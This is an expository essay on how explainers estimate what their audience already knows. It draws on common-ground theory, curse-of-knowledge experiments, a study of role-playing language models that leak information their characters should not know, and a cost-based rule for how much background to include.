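# Modelling what an audience already knows in explanation and answer generation

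## Common ground and what an explanation takes for granted

Explaining something to a person involves estimating what they already know. That estimate determines which words to define, which steps to leave out and how long the answer should be. Since the 1960s, philosophers and psychologists have studied how people in conversation work out what knowledge they share. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT now face the same problem on a very large scale, because their systems answer questions from people ranging from complete beginners to experts. An answer's *audience* is the readers the writer has in mind, described by what they already know about the subject.

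Take the question "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" An answer for a ten-year-old might run:

> Bacteria are living things too small to see, and some make you ill. Each one has a tough wall that stops it from bursting. Some antibiotics spoil the wall while the bacterium is building it, so the bacterium pops. The cells in your body don't have a wall like that, so the medicine can't hurt them in the same way. Other antibiotics jam the tiny machines that bacteria need to grow.

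An answer for a pharmacology student might run:

> Beta-lactams acylate the transpeptidases that cross-link peptidoglycan, and the growing cell lyses. Macrolides inhibit translation at the 50S ribosomal subunit, and tetracyclines at the 30S. Fluoroquinolones trap DNA gyrase and topoisomerase IV on cleaved DNA. These drugs are selectively toxic largely because human cells lack their targets or have structurally different versions of them.

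Both answers begin with the attack on the bacterial wall. The writer of the child's version assumes the reader knows the words "ill", "medicine" and "wall", and knows that things under pressure burst. The riskiest word is "cells", which some ten-year-olds have met at school and others have not. The writer of the student's version assumes the reader knows a dozen technical terms, as well as facts that are not in the text: that the bacterial wall is made of peptidoglycan, that "translation" here means building proteins, and that a cell with a faulty wall takes in water until it bursts. *Background detail* is a definition, fact or step that the writer includes because the reader cannot follow the rest without it. The sentence about the tough wall is background detail for the child, but the student does not need it.

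### Knowing what the other person knows

A writer can safely leave out what is already in the *common ground*, which is whatever the parties to a conversation take to be shared knowledge and assume the others also take to be shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example of Betty, who emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men know about her visit, but it isn't common ground between them because neither knows that the other knows. It would have been if she had sent one email to both.

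David Lewis gave what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* calls the first full-fledged philosophical analysis of the idea, in his book *Convention* (1969). His definition, which Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, examines in detail, starts from some publicly available state of affairs, call it A. A makes a proposition common knowledge in a group when three conditions hold:

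1. Each member has reason to believe that A is the case.
2. A gives each of them reason to believe that all the others have that reason too.
3. A gives each of them reason to believe the proposition.

Betty's joint email meets all three conditions because the address line shows each man that the other has received it. Her separate emails don't meet the second condition.

From these conditions Lewis derived an endless chain in which each member has reason to believe the proposition, reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it, and so on. Vromen points out that the derivation also requires the members to have reason to think that they share background information and standards of inference closely enough for A to indicate the same conclusions to all of them. This premise often fails between an expert and a novice. If a pharmacist and a child look together at a bottle marked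 "amoxicillin", the pharmacist can infer from the label that the contents are a beta-lactam, but the child cannot, so looking at it together does not make that fact common ground.

In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) loosened the requirement of belief. A proposition is common ground when all the participants accept it for the purposes of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, and so on. A speaker *presupposes* whatever they believe to be common ground, so each speaker has their own presuppositions, and these can be mistaken. Stalnaker calls a context defective when the participants presuppose different things, and he notes that all of them may be unaware of the difference.

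Whether a listener understands an ordinary sentence can depend on several layers of "I know that you know", as Clark and Marshall showed in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981) with a story about a cinema. Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is playing tonight at the Roxy. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Ann wants to ask Bob whether he has ever seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight". If only Ann has read the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film. Suppose that Bob has read it too and circled it, and that Ann has seen his circle without his knowing. Ann now knows that Bob knows, but Bob believes that she still has the old film in mind and will probably take her to mean that one. Suppose instead that Ann marked the correction and secretly watched Bob notice her mark. Bob now knows that Ann knows, but he believes she thinks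 he has seen only the old listing, so he may still misunderstand her question. Clark and Marshall added a further version involving a mirror and gave a method for constructing endlessly more.

If speakers had to check every layer of what each person knows about what the others know, they would never finish a single noun phrase, yet people produce one in a second or two. Even the first four layers are unmanageable. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts 30 separate statements in them for two people and more than 11,000 for a guide with nine tourists.

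Clark and Marshall doubted that people normally solve this problem by checking three or four layers and stopping. In a 1970 study that they cite, fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could handle a relation of the form "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows", yet children of six to eight already refer to things successfully much of the time. Clark and Marshall conceded that this evidence was far from decisive, because the studies required explicit talk about other people's thoughts. Their main argument was that people should check for evidence that supports all the layers, rather than check the layers themselves. Suppose Ann and Bob sit across a table with a lit candle between them. Ann can see the candle and can see Bob looking at it, and she assumes that he is paying attention and reasons much as she does. That is enough to support every layer without her working through any of them.

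According to Clark and Marshall, the weaker a speaker's evidence of common ground, the stronger the assumptions the speaker must add to conclude that it exists. Someone who explains antibiotics to an absent stranger has almost no evidence of what the stranger knows and must rely almost entirely on assumptions.

### Membership and shared history

People judge their common ground from cues instead of working through an endless chain of what each knows about the other's knowledge. Most of these cues point to one of two sources, which Clark (1996) calls communal and personal in *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*.

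*Communal common ground* is the knowledge people can assume they share because they belong to the same community. Once two people have established that both are ophthalmologists, each can assume the other knows what any ophthalmologist knows about eyes, even if they have just met. Nationality, profession, hobbies, schooling and age group all support such assumptions. A teacher who knows what the syllabus covers by the age of ten knows whether ten-year-olds can be expected to understand the word "cell". Outsiders know what kinds of things a community's members know without knowing those things themselves, as most people know that pharmacists understand how drugs act. Membership also affects what words mean. Clark's example is "fruit", which botanists apply to the ripened ovary of a plant whether or not anyone would eat it. "Culture" likewise means different things to a microbiologist and a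 museum visitor.

People can be good at judging what other members of their own community know. In a study by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss that Clark reports, Columbia University students rated how recognisable fifteen public figures would be to other Columbia students. The ratings correlated at 0.95 with the share of students who could name each face. That share ranged from 93% for Woody Allen to zero for the financier T. Boone Pickens. This is close to the easiest case, since the students were judging people much like themselves.

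People also quickly infer from small signs which communities someone belongs to. When a student with a local accent asked pedestrians in Boston for directions to a department store, they answered briefly. When he added that he was from out of town, or merely put on a rural Missouri accent, they gave longer directions with more landmarks. In another experiment, one person told another how to arrange postcards of New York landmarks, and neither knew beforehand whether the other was a New Yorker. After two postcards, they could tell 85% of the time, from cues such as whether their partner named the building or described the picture.

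*Personal common ground* comes from what particular people have seen, done or said together, including everything said so far in the present conversation. Clark compares the memory behind communal common ground to an encyclopedia and the memory behind personal common ground to a diary. Personal common ground can override assumptions based on the communities someone belongs to. For example, a ten-year-old who has spent a month in hospital with a stubborn infection may well know what a resistant strain is, and the nurse who explained it to her can use the term without defining it again.

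### Presupposition and accommodation

Speakers can rely on something before it is common ground. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, observed that when someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition is normally created at once, within certain limits and provided nobody objects. He called this *accommodation*. In the standard example, which Stalnaker analyses, Alice says that she cannot come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob did not know that she had a sister, but he adds this to what he takes for granted and carries on, because both of them assume that Alice knows whether she has one.

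Explanations often present a new fact as if the reader already knew it. A reader who trusts the writer will accept "Because bacteria have a wall that your cells lack, a drug can attack the wall and spare you" without pausing, even if the difference between the cells is new to them. This works less well when the new fact is one the reader would want to stop at. Stalnaker borrows an example from the linguist Kai von Fintel, in which a daughter tells her father she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle, when he has not heard of any fiancé. "Since antibiotics do nothing for your cold" has a similar effect on a patient who came in to ask for them.

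Accommodation can also fail outright. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice waves vaguely towards several women and says "she is the senior senator from California". Bob can tell that Alice takes one of them to be the obvious referent, but he cannot tell which, so he has no definite assumption to adopt. A missing concept causes the same trouble. A child who reads that beta-lactams acylate the transpeptidases can accept that transpeptidases exist, and may even gather that bacteria need them. But the only clue to what they do is that they cross-link peptidoglycan, another word the child lacks, so being willing to go along with the writer does not help. A writer can supply a missing fact in a subordinate clause, but a missing concept calls for background detail or another way to make the point.

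### Nods, print and chat

Lewis's proviso that nobody objects matters only where somebody could object, as people in conversation usually can. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that before speakers treat an utterance as part of the common ground, they look for evidence that the other person has understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. This process is *grounding*. The evidence can be a nod, an "uh huh", a fitting reply or simply continued attention. Moves that build or check understanding in this way are *grounding acts*.

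Clark and Brennan reproduce an exchange in which an expert helps a novice assemble a pump. The expert mentions the spout, adds that he means the little one that looks like the end of an oil can, and pauses. He says where to put it only after the novice says "okay". A speaker explaining something face to face can work this way throughout, checking each term with the listener before relying on it. A poor first guess about the listener does little harm, because the listener will soon correct it.

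A writer in print can't see where a reader gets lost. Clark and Brennan compare media by eight properties that affect grounding. Face-to-face talk has six of them; for example, the parties can see each other and can send signals while the other is still speaking. Letters have two, which partly compensate: the writer can revise before sending, and the reader can reread. Clark and Brennan set books and newspapers aside as one-way media, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science briefly describes how reporters have to imagine the class of people they are writing for and infer what communal common ground they share with them. Personal common ground is mostly unavailable, and the class may be mixed. A chemistry professor has to decide whether to pitch a lecture at the best-prepared students, the worst-prepared or both, and a judge has to speak to lawyers and jurors in the same sentence. Either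 antibiotics answer, printed in a newspaper, would fail many of its readers.

Chatting with an assistant has features of both conversation and print. In Clark and Brennan's scheme, it is closest to typed conversation between two terminals, where turns arrive promptly and in order and the text stays on the screen. A user can ask "what is peptidoglycan?" and get a repair. But the user cannot signal understanding partway through a reply, and the assistant may write several hundred words in response to one line from a stranger.

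It is also unclear how much a user and a chatbot can take for granted about each other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that chatbots have no biography and belong to no community except that of English speakers, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether they can bring up leptons. This is less true now, because current assistants can discuss leptons at length and some keep notes from earlier sessions. But it is still unclear who is asking when a new user types a question without any context.

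Conversations seem to default to small talk when neither side has anything to go on. In *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, Skantze and Doğruöz (2023) describe their earlier analysis of published conversations with Meena, a 2020 Google chatbot that users could talk to about anything. Almost all of the conversations were small talk. So were those between Google employees who were paired at random and likewise given no instructions, which suggests that the cause was the lack of context rather than the chatbot. Today's assistants answer questions and help with work, which gives both sides a shared purpose, but that purpose doesn't indicate whether a child or a pharmacology student typed the question.

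### How assistants learn which answer to give

How an assistant handles that uncertainty depends heavily on its training, which begins with prediction. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that a language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and estimates how probable each possible next token is. Training compares the estimate with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable in that context. The training text comes from millions of web pages and hundreds of thousands of books. It includes explanations for children and for specialists, so a model can learn to write both, but prediction alone does not determine which kind a user should get.

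Developers therefore add training on human preferences. They have the assistant produce two or more answers to the same question and ask a *rater*, either a person or a model standing in for one, which is better. They use these judgements, called *preference data*, to train a second model, the *reward model*, to give high scores to the kind of answer raters chose. The assistant then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT. Skantze and Doğruöz point out that a chatbot trained this way behaves in ways specific to the instructions its developers gave the raters.

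Suppose raters see the two antibiotics answers as such a pair, with no information about who asked the question. A pharmacist might well pick the one with the transpeptidases, and a parent the one in which the bacterium pops. If most of the raters resemble the parent, the reward model will learn to favour the simpler answer, and the assistant will lean towards it for everyone who asks the question, including pharmacology students.

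## The curse of knowledge in people and in language models

A pharmacist who prefers the answer that mentions transpeptidases may also believe that most readers could follow it. People who know something tend to overestimate how many others know it, a bias that psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) took the name from a suggestion by Robin Hogarth and defined the bias mathematically in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*.

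Suppose one person has information I₀ and another has I₁, which includes all of I₀ and something more. Write E(X | I₀) for the best forecast of a quantity X from I₀ alone. When the better-informed person predicts the other's forecast, they should set the extra information aside and answer E(X | I₀). In the model that Camerer and colleagues tested, the answer slides towards what the better-informed person knows:

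> predicted forecast = w × E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) × E(X | I₀)

If w is 0, there is no bias. If w is 1, the better-informed person treats everyone else as equally well informed.

To measure w, Camerer and colleagues had 51 business students read investment reports on eight real companies and predict each company's 1980 earnings per share. Other students read the same reports with the actual 1980 figure included, and earned money for guessing the first group's average prediction to within 10%. One company, Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.66 a share. If the first group had predicted $3.46 on average and an informed student guessed $3.56 (both figures are invented), w would be 0.5. The informed students' guesses leaned towards the actual earnings, while guesses by another 31 students who hadn't seen the actual earnings did not.

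The Diamond Shamrock report suggests how this happens. According to the report, an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and the effect should be smaller in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. To someone who knows this, the remark about the acquisition looks like the vital clue, and it seems any reader would have used it. Similarly, a pharmacologist may feel that "the drug blocks wall-building" obviously implies that the bacterium bursts, because she already knows about the water pressure inside the cell.

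### Tunes, telephones and trivia

Explainers also have more in mind than they convey to their audience. Newton (1990) asked people to tap out a popular tune with a finger and estimate how likely a listener was to recognise it. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, the tappers chose from 25 well-known songs, and listeners identified three of the 120 they heard (2.5%). The tappers had expected about 50%, according to an article quoted on the blog *Things of Interest and Fascination* (2006). Listeners heard only the knocking, without the melody that tappers could hear in their heads. Newton argued that people fail to notice how little their actions convey of what they are thinking.

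Ordinary speech gives listeners much more to go on, but speakers still overestimate how well listeners understand them. Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly studied 40 pairs of speakers and listeners, using material the speakers knew was ambiguous. In nearly half the cases where speakers thought the listener had understood them, the listener had not, according to Schonwlad in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*.

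Experts similarly underestimate how long beginners need to learn a task. In 1999 Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long someone who had never used a mobile phone would take to learn simple tasks, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. People with more expertise underestimated the time by more, according to the training company OpenSesame.

These results are compatible with the success of the Columbia students who judged which public figures their fellow students would recognise, because the high correlation in that study shows only that the students knew which faces were better known than others. A person can rank items perfectly and still put every estimate 20 points too high. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, distinguish *resolution*, which is how well someone tells easy items from hard ones, from *calibration*, which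 is how close their average estimate comes to the true average. An explainer needs good calibration to decide how much background to give overall, and good resolution to decide which terms to define.

Tullis and Feder found that learning answers made students worse at judging both how many others would know them and which questions others would find harder. They gave 131 students 40 trivia questions that, on average, 44% of a separate sample of students could answer. The participants answered each question, saw the correct answer, and then estimated what percentage of other students would know it without having studied it. They repeated this for all the questions until they had gone through them three times. Their own scores rose from 43% to 88%, but their average overestimate of other students grew from 9 to 12 percentage points, and the correlation between their estimates and the questions'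 true difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49. These changes are small, but the students had studied for only a few minutes, whereas an expert such as a pharmacist has studied for years.

Estimates of what a listener knows matter because speakers use them to decide what to say. In *I Know What You Know*, Lau, Chiu and Hong refined the method Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss had used and found firmer evidence that speakers do this.

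### Vicki's violin

A much-repeated experiment tests whether people's own knowledge biases their predictions about another person, even when they know exactly what that person has seen. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom introduced it in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007). Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin and then rearranges the four containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Some participants are told that the violin is now in the red container, while others are told only that the sister moved it. They all estimate how likely Vicki is to look first in each container.

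Vicki knows the same thing in both cases, so the estimates should match. But participants who knew where the violin was gave the red container a 34% chance on average, compared with 23% from those who did not. Knowing that the violin was in a purple container in a different spot made no reliable difference. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's own knowledge sways their predictions when they can find a plausible reason for the other person to act in line with it, such as Vicki returning to the old spot.

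With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could only roughly estimate the effect's size. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran it seven more times with 3,074 people in total. Six of the seven results were in the same direction as the original, but the combined effect was 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. In their largest experiment, the two averages were 22% and 17%. They concluded that an effect this small may not matter much when people reason about each other in everyday life.

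Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, proposed a reason for the smaller effect. Vicki was East Asian in most of the seven experiments, so some participants may have seen her as unlike themselves and projected less of their own knowledge onto her. Farrar and Ostojić tested this in three experiments with 1,308 people, using a character of the participants' own ethnicity, a character of another ethnicity, and a dog. In the first experiment, the effect for the same-ethnicity character was 0.468, almost exactly the original figure. Across all three experiments, however, the bias was about as large for the dog as for the same-ethnicity character. The results confirmed that the bias exists but did not support the proposed explanation for the smaller effect in the replications.

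Samuel (2022), in *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?*, also questioned whether comparing people who know an outcome with people who don't isolates the effect of knowing it, since not knowing changes predictions too. In two of his experiments, people who knew only that a ball had moved assigned more probability to boxes the story had never mentioned than people who knew where it had gone. Samuel suggests that the bias is more likely when people deliberate under uncertainty.

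Someone who writes for strangers faces far more uncertainty than these participants, who had a complete record of what Vicki saw. The trivia experiment is closer to the writer's situation because its participants had to estimate what unseen people had learned over a lifetime.

### Why it happens and what reduces it

One explanation, which Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed and Farrar and Ostojić summarise, is that people start from their own view and adjust it step by step towards the other person's, but stop too soon. This predicts that their estimates will fall between their own knowledge and the truth, as those of Camerer's informed students did. It also suggests that people with a good reason to keep adjusting should show less bias, but Tullis and Feder cite a study of accounting decisions in which rewards and penalties made no difference. Some psychologists think that people start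 from their own view only when the other person resembles them, but the result with the dog counts against that.

A second explanation is that people cannot suppress what they know. If so, Tullis and Feder reasoned, participants should rely too much on their own experience of a question, and this over-reliance should grow as they learn the answers. They measured reliance by how closely each person's estimates followed that person's own success and speed in answering, and the usefulness of that experience by how closely success and speed followed the questions' true difficulty. Participants relied on their experience too much in the first round, but over the next two rounds their reliance on it fell faster than its usefulness did. In a later experiment, Tullis and Feder reduced people's reliance on their own knowledge, but the estimates became no more accurate.

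Tullis and Feder concluded that learners lose information they once had about how hard questions are. A student who struggles with a question has some evidence that it is hard. Once the student can answer almost every question within a few seconds, success and speed no longer distinguish the hard questions from the easy ones, and the student has no other evidence to use instead.

A third explanation is that people who recall an answer easily assume that anyone else would too. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* favours this account over a failure of suppression because familiar answers biased children's estimates and unfamiliar ones did not. If children could not suppress what they knew, an unfamiliar answer they had just learned should also have biased them. The account fits adults less well. In the trivia experiment, average answering time fell from 10.6 to 4.2 seconds over the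 three rounds, but the average estimate of what others knew rose only from 53% to 57%. Those participants must have largely discounted how easily the answers now came to them, perhaps because the instructions reminded them that other students had not studied.

Efforts to correct the bias by changing how people think have mostly failed. Tullis and Feder cite studies in which neither explicit warnings nor instructions to focus on the other person's perspective helped. Camerer and colleagues told 13 of their informed students the true answer after each guess, and these students did no better than 19 who received no feedback.

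Camerer and colleagues had two groups of nine informed students trade assets that paid out the average prediction of the earlier, uninformed group, so traders who let the actual earnings influence their prices risked losing money. The traders' estimates afterwards showed about half as much bias as those of students who had worked alone. The comparison is imperfect, because the traders and the solitary students attended different universities and the difference in bias was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Camerer and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the less biased traders, who made slightly more of the bids and offers and so influenced the rest, whereas an author working alone has no one to correct them in this way.

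Experts also can't rely on remembering what it was like to be a beginner. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's upcoming visit to the Soviet Union. After learning what had happened, they tried to recall their estimates, and their memories shifted towards the actual outcome. It is safer to ask someone who still lacks the knowledge, as Camerer's uninformed students could predict one another without bias. The same advice applies to raters who judge answers meant for other people.

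### Characters who know too much

A language model's training covers more pharmacology, law, music theory and plumbing than most of its users will ever learn. If the trivia results applied to language models, they would be bad at judging what people find hard. A model can immediately answer nearly every common question, so its own performance is weak evidence of which questions a student would miss. But its training text also includes textbooks for beginners and questions from confused people, which are evidence of what people don't know.

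A model can fail an uninformed reader in two ways. It may misjudge what the reader knows, or it may judge correctly but not use that judgment when it writes. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested the second failure with characters in games and simulations. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. The model that writes the character's reply receives the Spanish sentence, which it can translate, and a list of the languages the character speaks, so it should reply that the character did not understand.

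A reply that mentions a warehouse could be a lucky guess, so Zhang gave each of the 480 scenes a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. A reply earns a point if it names something from its own scene's hidden fact and loses one if it names something from the twin's. A character who always says "check the basement" gains a point in one version and loses it in the other. The score, *net use*, is about zero for guessing and 100 points if every reply uses its own scene's fact and none uses the twin's.

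Net use across eleven open-weight models was 67 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for English speech that the scene description marked as inaudible. Most of the models had read the description correctly. When Zhang asked separately whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Net use in the correctly answered scenes was still 68 points. In one reply, the character complained of not understanding a word but then leaked what had been said by mentioning the parking lot.

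The models used the hidden content even when the companion did not ask for it. Net use was 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, and 50 when the question was what to do next. Larger models often did worse. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use in the language scenes rose from 14 points for the smallest model to 83 for one about 11 times its size. This may simply be because a very small model is less able to use the foreign sentence, though the pattern resembles the way human experts misjudge beginners more.

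Zhang found the same failure with actions the character could not see and private messages the character could not read. The failure also affected where characters searched. When they had two places to choose from, switching the hidden fact from one to the other made them choose the matching place 49 to 63 points more often. The violin experiment tests for the same kind of error. In the original version, people who knew where the violin was gave that container estimates 11 points higher than people who didn't.

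Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely used the hidden content. They still reported speech that the character could understand in about 99% of replies, so they were not simply refusing to answer. The table gives their net use in points, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. The last column shows results for a second set of scenes with a plainer format, before and after Zhang gave those scenes the first set's instructions, character description, data layout and question.

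| Model | Unknown language | Unheard speech | Unheard speech, plain format → first format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 → 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 → 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 → 67.2 |

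Good behaviour in one format was therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in another. This was even clearer in two smaller open-weight models, whose scores shifted after changes that did not affect what the character could hear. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data, and Qwen3.8-27B went from 9 to 68 when only the character description changed.

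Zhang's explanation is that models continue the scene as an author who sees everything. Fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports things the characters missed, so models have been trained on many examples of this kind of writing. Net use was only 6 points lower when Zhang asked the models to write the character's line as the scene's author instead of playing the character, which supports this explanation. Reasoning at length before replying rarely helped the open-weight models, but it cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's score in the language scenes from 26 points to 3.

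Telling a model that the character knew only what it could perceive and understand reduced net use by about 20 points. Asking the model to list what the character could perceive, and then to answer from that list, reduced net use by 65% on average. This worked only when the list was accurate, and some models included the hidden fact in it. Zhang filtered the scene before giving it to the model, replacing each hidden event with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." This reduced net use from 61 points to zero, and characters still reported what they were allowed to know. The method requires an accurate record of what each character can perceive, which a game has.

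### From characters to readers

Speaking as someone who knows less is a different task from explaining something to that person. The character who speaks no Spanish should leave the mirror out of the reply. An assistant that explains antibiotics to a child has to draw on the biology of cell walls, select what the child can follow and add the background the child lacks. Filtering the input cannot achieve this, because a model without the biology could not explain antibiotics. Zhang's scenes also specify what the character can perceive, while most users never mention what they know. The scores therefore do not measure how often assistants give explanations that are too advanced for the reader.

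The gap between stating what someone knows and acting on it is more likely to carry over, since it also appears in other tasks. Zhang cites a 2026 study by Yuling Gu and colleagues in which models correctly answered what a character in a story knew but then mispredicted what the character would do. Zhang also cites research that found models disclose private information even when they can state the norms against doing so. An assistant might likewise agree that ten-year-olds do not know the word "peptidoglycan" and then use it without a definition in an answer for a ten-year-old. To detect this, a tester has to ask the assistant what ten-year-olds know and also read an answer it writes for one.

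Tullis and Feder's materials could be used to test directly for the other failure, misjudging what people know. A tester could give a model the 40 trivia questions, ask what percentage of students would know each answer, and compare its estimates with the students' actual results. The model should not have seen those results in training, and the tester should specify which students it is to predict, since a question about American sport may be easy in Arizona and hard in Groningen. Calibration and resolution should be scored separately, because developers could use subtraction to correct estimates that were all too high by the same amount, but not to correct a wrong ranking of the questions. If a model ranked them wrongly, its explanations might define words the reader already knew and leave difficult ones unexplained.

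## How much background to include, as a decision under uncertainty

A writer who knows exactly how many readers understand a term still has to decide whether to define it. If nine in ten readers know that the water inside a bacterium puts it under pressure, saying so wastes their time but helps the tenth. A simple method from decision theory is to assign a number to the harm each kind of mistake does, then choose the option with the lower average harm.

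### A rule for one item

Suppose a reader knows some item of background with probability p. Omitting the item costs nothing if the reader knows it, and costs L if they don't, because they lose whatever part of the answer depends on it. Including the item costs c if the reader already knows it, in time and distraction, and nothing if they need it. The average costs are:

> omitting: (1 − p) × L
>
> including: p × c

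Including the item is cheaper when p × c is less than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to:

> p < L / (L + c)

If L is 10 and c is 1, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, so the writer should include many things that most readers know. These two costs are invented, like every other cost in this section that does not come from a named study. Only their ratio affects the threshold. If boring a reader were as bad as losing one, the threshold would be 0.5.

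L can differ greatly between items in the same answer. In the pharmacology student's answer, a reader who doesn't know the label "50S" can still gather that macrolides act on some part of the ribosome, but a reader who thinks "translation" is about languages won't understand the sentence at all.

Under this rule, the curse of knowledge does harm when it pushes a writer's estimate of how many readers know an item above the threshold for omitting it. Tullis and Feder's students ended up overestimating what others knew by 12 percentage points. A writer with the same bias would estimate that 97% of readers know an item that only 85% know, and would omit it, for an average loss of 1.5 instead of 0.85. For an item that 40% know, the bias wouldn't change the decision, because 52% is still far below the threshold.

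### Ten items and two kinds of reader

Suppose an answer relies on ten such items, and 90% of its readers know all ten while 10% know none. Each item has a p of 0.9, just below the threshold, so a writer who applied the rule to each item separately would include all ten.

| Strategy | Cost to a reader who knows all ten | Cost to a reader who knows none | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include everything | 10 | 0 | 9 |
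| Omit everything | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Know the reader's type and match it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess the type, wrong at rate e for both types | 10e | 100e | 19e |

Each item-by-item decision is correct given only p, but together they make the average loss 9 higher than necessary. The rule doesn't account for the fact that these readers know either all ten items or none. If the items were independent, finding out whether a reader knew one of them would reduce the average loss by 0.9, since it would settle only that item. Here it settles all ten and reduces the average loss by 9, the most that any question to the reader could.

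Even a poor guess about a reader's level is better than including everything, as long as the error rate e is below about 0.47 (19e < 9). A guess that is wrong 40% of the time gives an average loss of 7.6. A writer who assumes that every reader is an expert is right 90% of the time but has an average loss of 10, because all the mistakes fall on the readers who have the most to lose. The share of correct guesses is therefore a poor measure of how well a writer guesses.

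The figure of 0.47 depends on the mix of readers. It is high here because including everything and omitting everything have almost the same expected loss, so a slight hint is enough to tip the choice. If half the readers knew nothing, including everything would have an expected loss of only 5, against 55e for a guess, so the guess would have to be wrong less than about 9% of the time to do better. With 99% experts, the best fixed policy is to omit everything, with an expected loss of 1, and the limit is again about 9%. Guessing most easily improves on a fixed policy when neither fixed policy is clearly better than the other.

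### Grice and the cooperative speaker

Philosophers of language described this trade-off before anyone quantified it. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed that people in conversation expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. From this he drew two maxims of quantity, which are that speakers should be as informative as required and that they should not be more informative than that. He compares this to helping someone mend a car. If the job needs four screws, the helper should hand over exactly four.

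Grice was unsure about the second maxim. One might object, he wrote, that giving too much information is "merely a waste of time". He answered that extra information can raise side issues and can mislead hearers into thinking there must be some point to it. An example he used for a different purpose shows how hearers can be misled. When asked how a friend is doing in his new job at a bank, someone replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet, and the listener wonders what the friend has been up to. A pharmacist who reads that bacteria are "living things too small to see" may likewise wonder whether the writer means something unusual or has mistaken her for a child. In the inclusion rule, the first maxim is about L and the second is about c, so Grice's doubt is about whether c includes anything besides reading time.

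The *rational speech act* framework turns the maxims into equations. In the basic version that *From partners to populations* (2021) sets out, a speaker wants a listener to pick out an object o, and each possible utterance u has a utility:

> U(u; o) = (1 − w) × log L₀(o | u) − w × c(u)

Here L₀ is an imagined listener, not a loss. The listener takes words literally and does not reason about the speaker's motives, and L₀(o | u) is the probability that they pick o after hearing u. Its logarithm is 0 if they are certain to pick o and becomes more negative as that becomes less likely. c(u) is the effort of producing the utterance, which is greater for longer ones, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on brevity. The speaker chooses u with probability proportional to exp(α × U). As *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) explains, a speaker with an α of 0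 picks at random among true utterances, and one with a very high α always picks the one with the highest U.

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) rewrites the speaker's choice as a product of truth, informativity and economy, and matches these to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. Economy is matched to manner because "be brief" is a maxim of manner. Grice's disputed second maxim of quantity, which is not to give more information than required, therefore has no term of its own. This fits his suspicion that another maxim would have the same effect.

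The basic model assumes that speaker and listener share fixed word meanings, but an explainer can't rely on this. One remedy is to average over two imagined listeners. Suppose a short explanation of why penicillin bursts bacteria leaves an informed reader certain of the point, but gives an uninformed reader only a 10% chance of getting it. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3. If a longer explanation makes both certain, and w is 0.5, the speaker should add the extra sentences when (1 − p) × 2.3 exceeds c, the penalty for their length. This is the inclusion rule again with L at 2.3, except that the penalty now applies to every reader, including those who need the extra sentences. The threshold therefore becomes 1 − c/L. With the earlier values of L = 10 and c = 1, it falls only from 0.91 to 0.90, but that is enough to make including everything and omitting everything tie exactly in the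 ten-item example.

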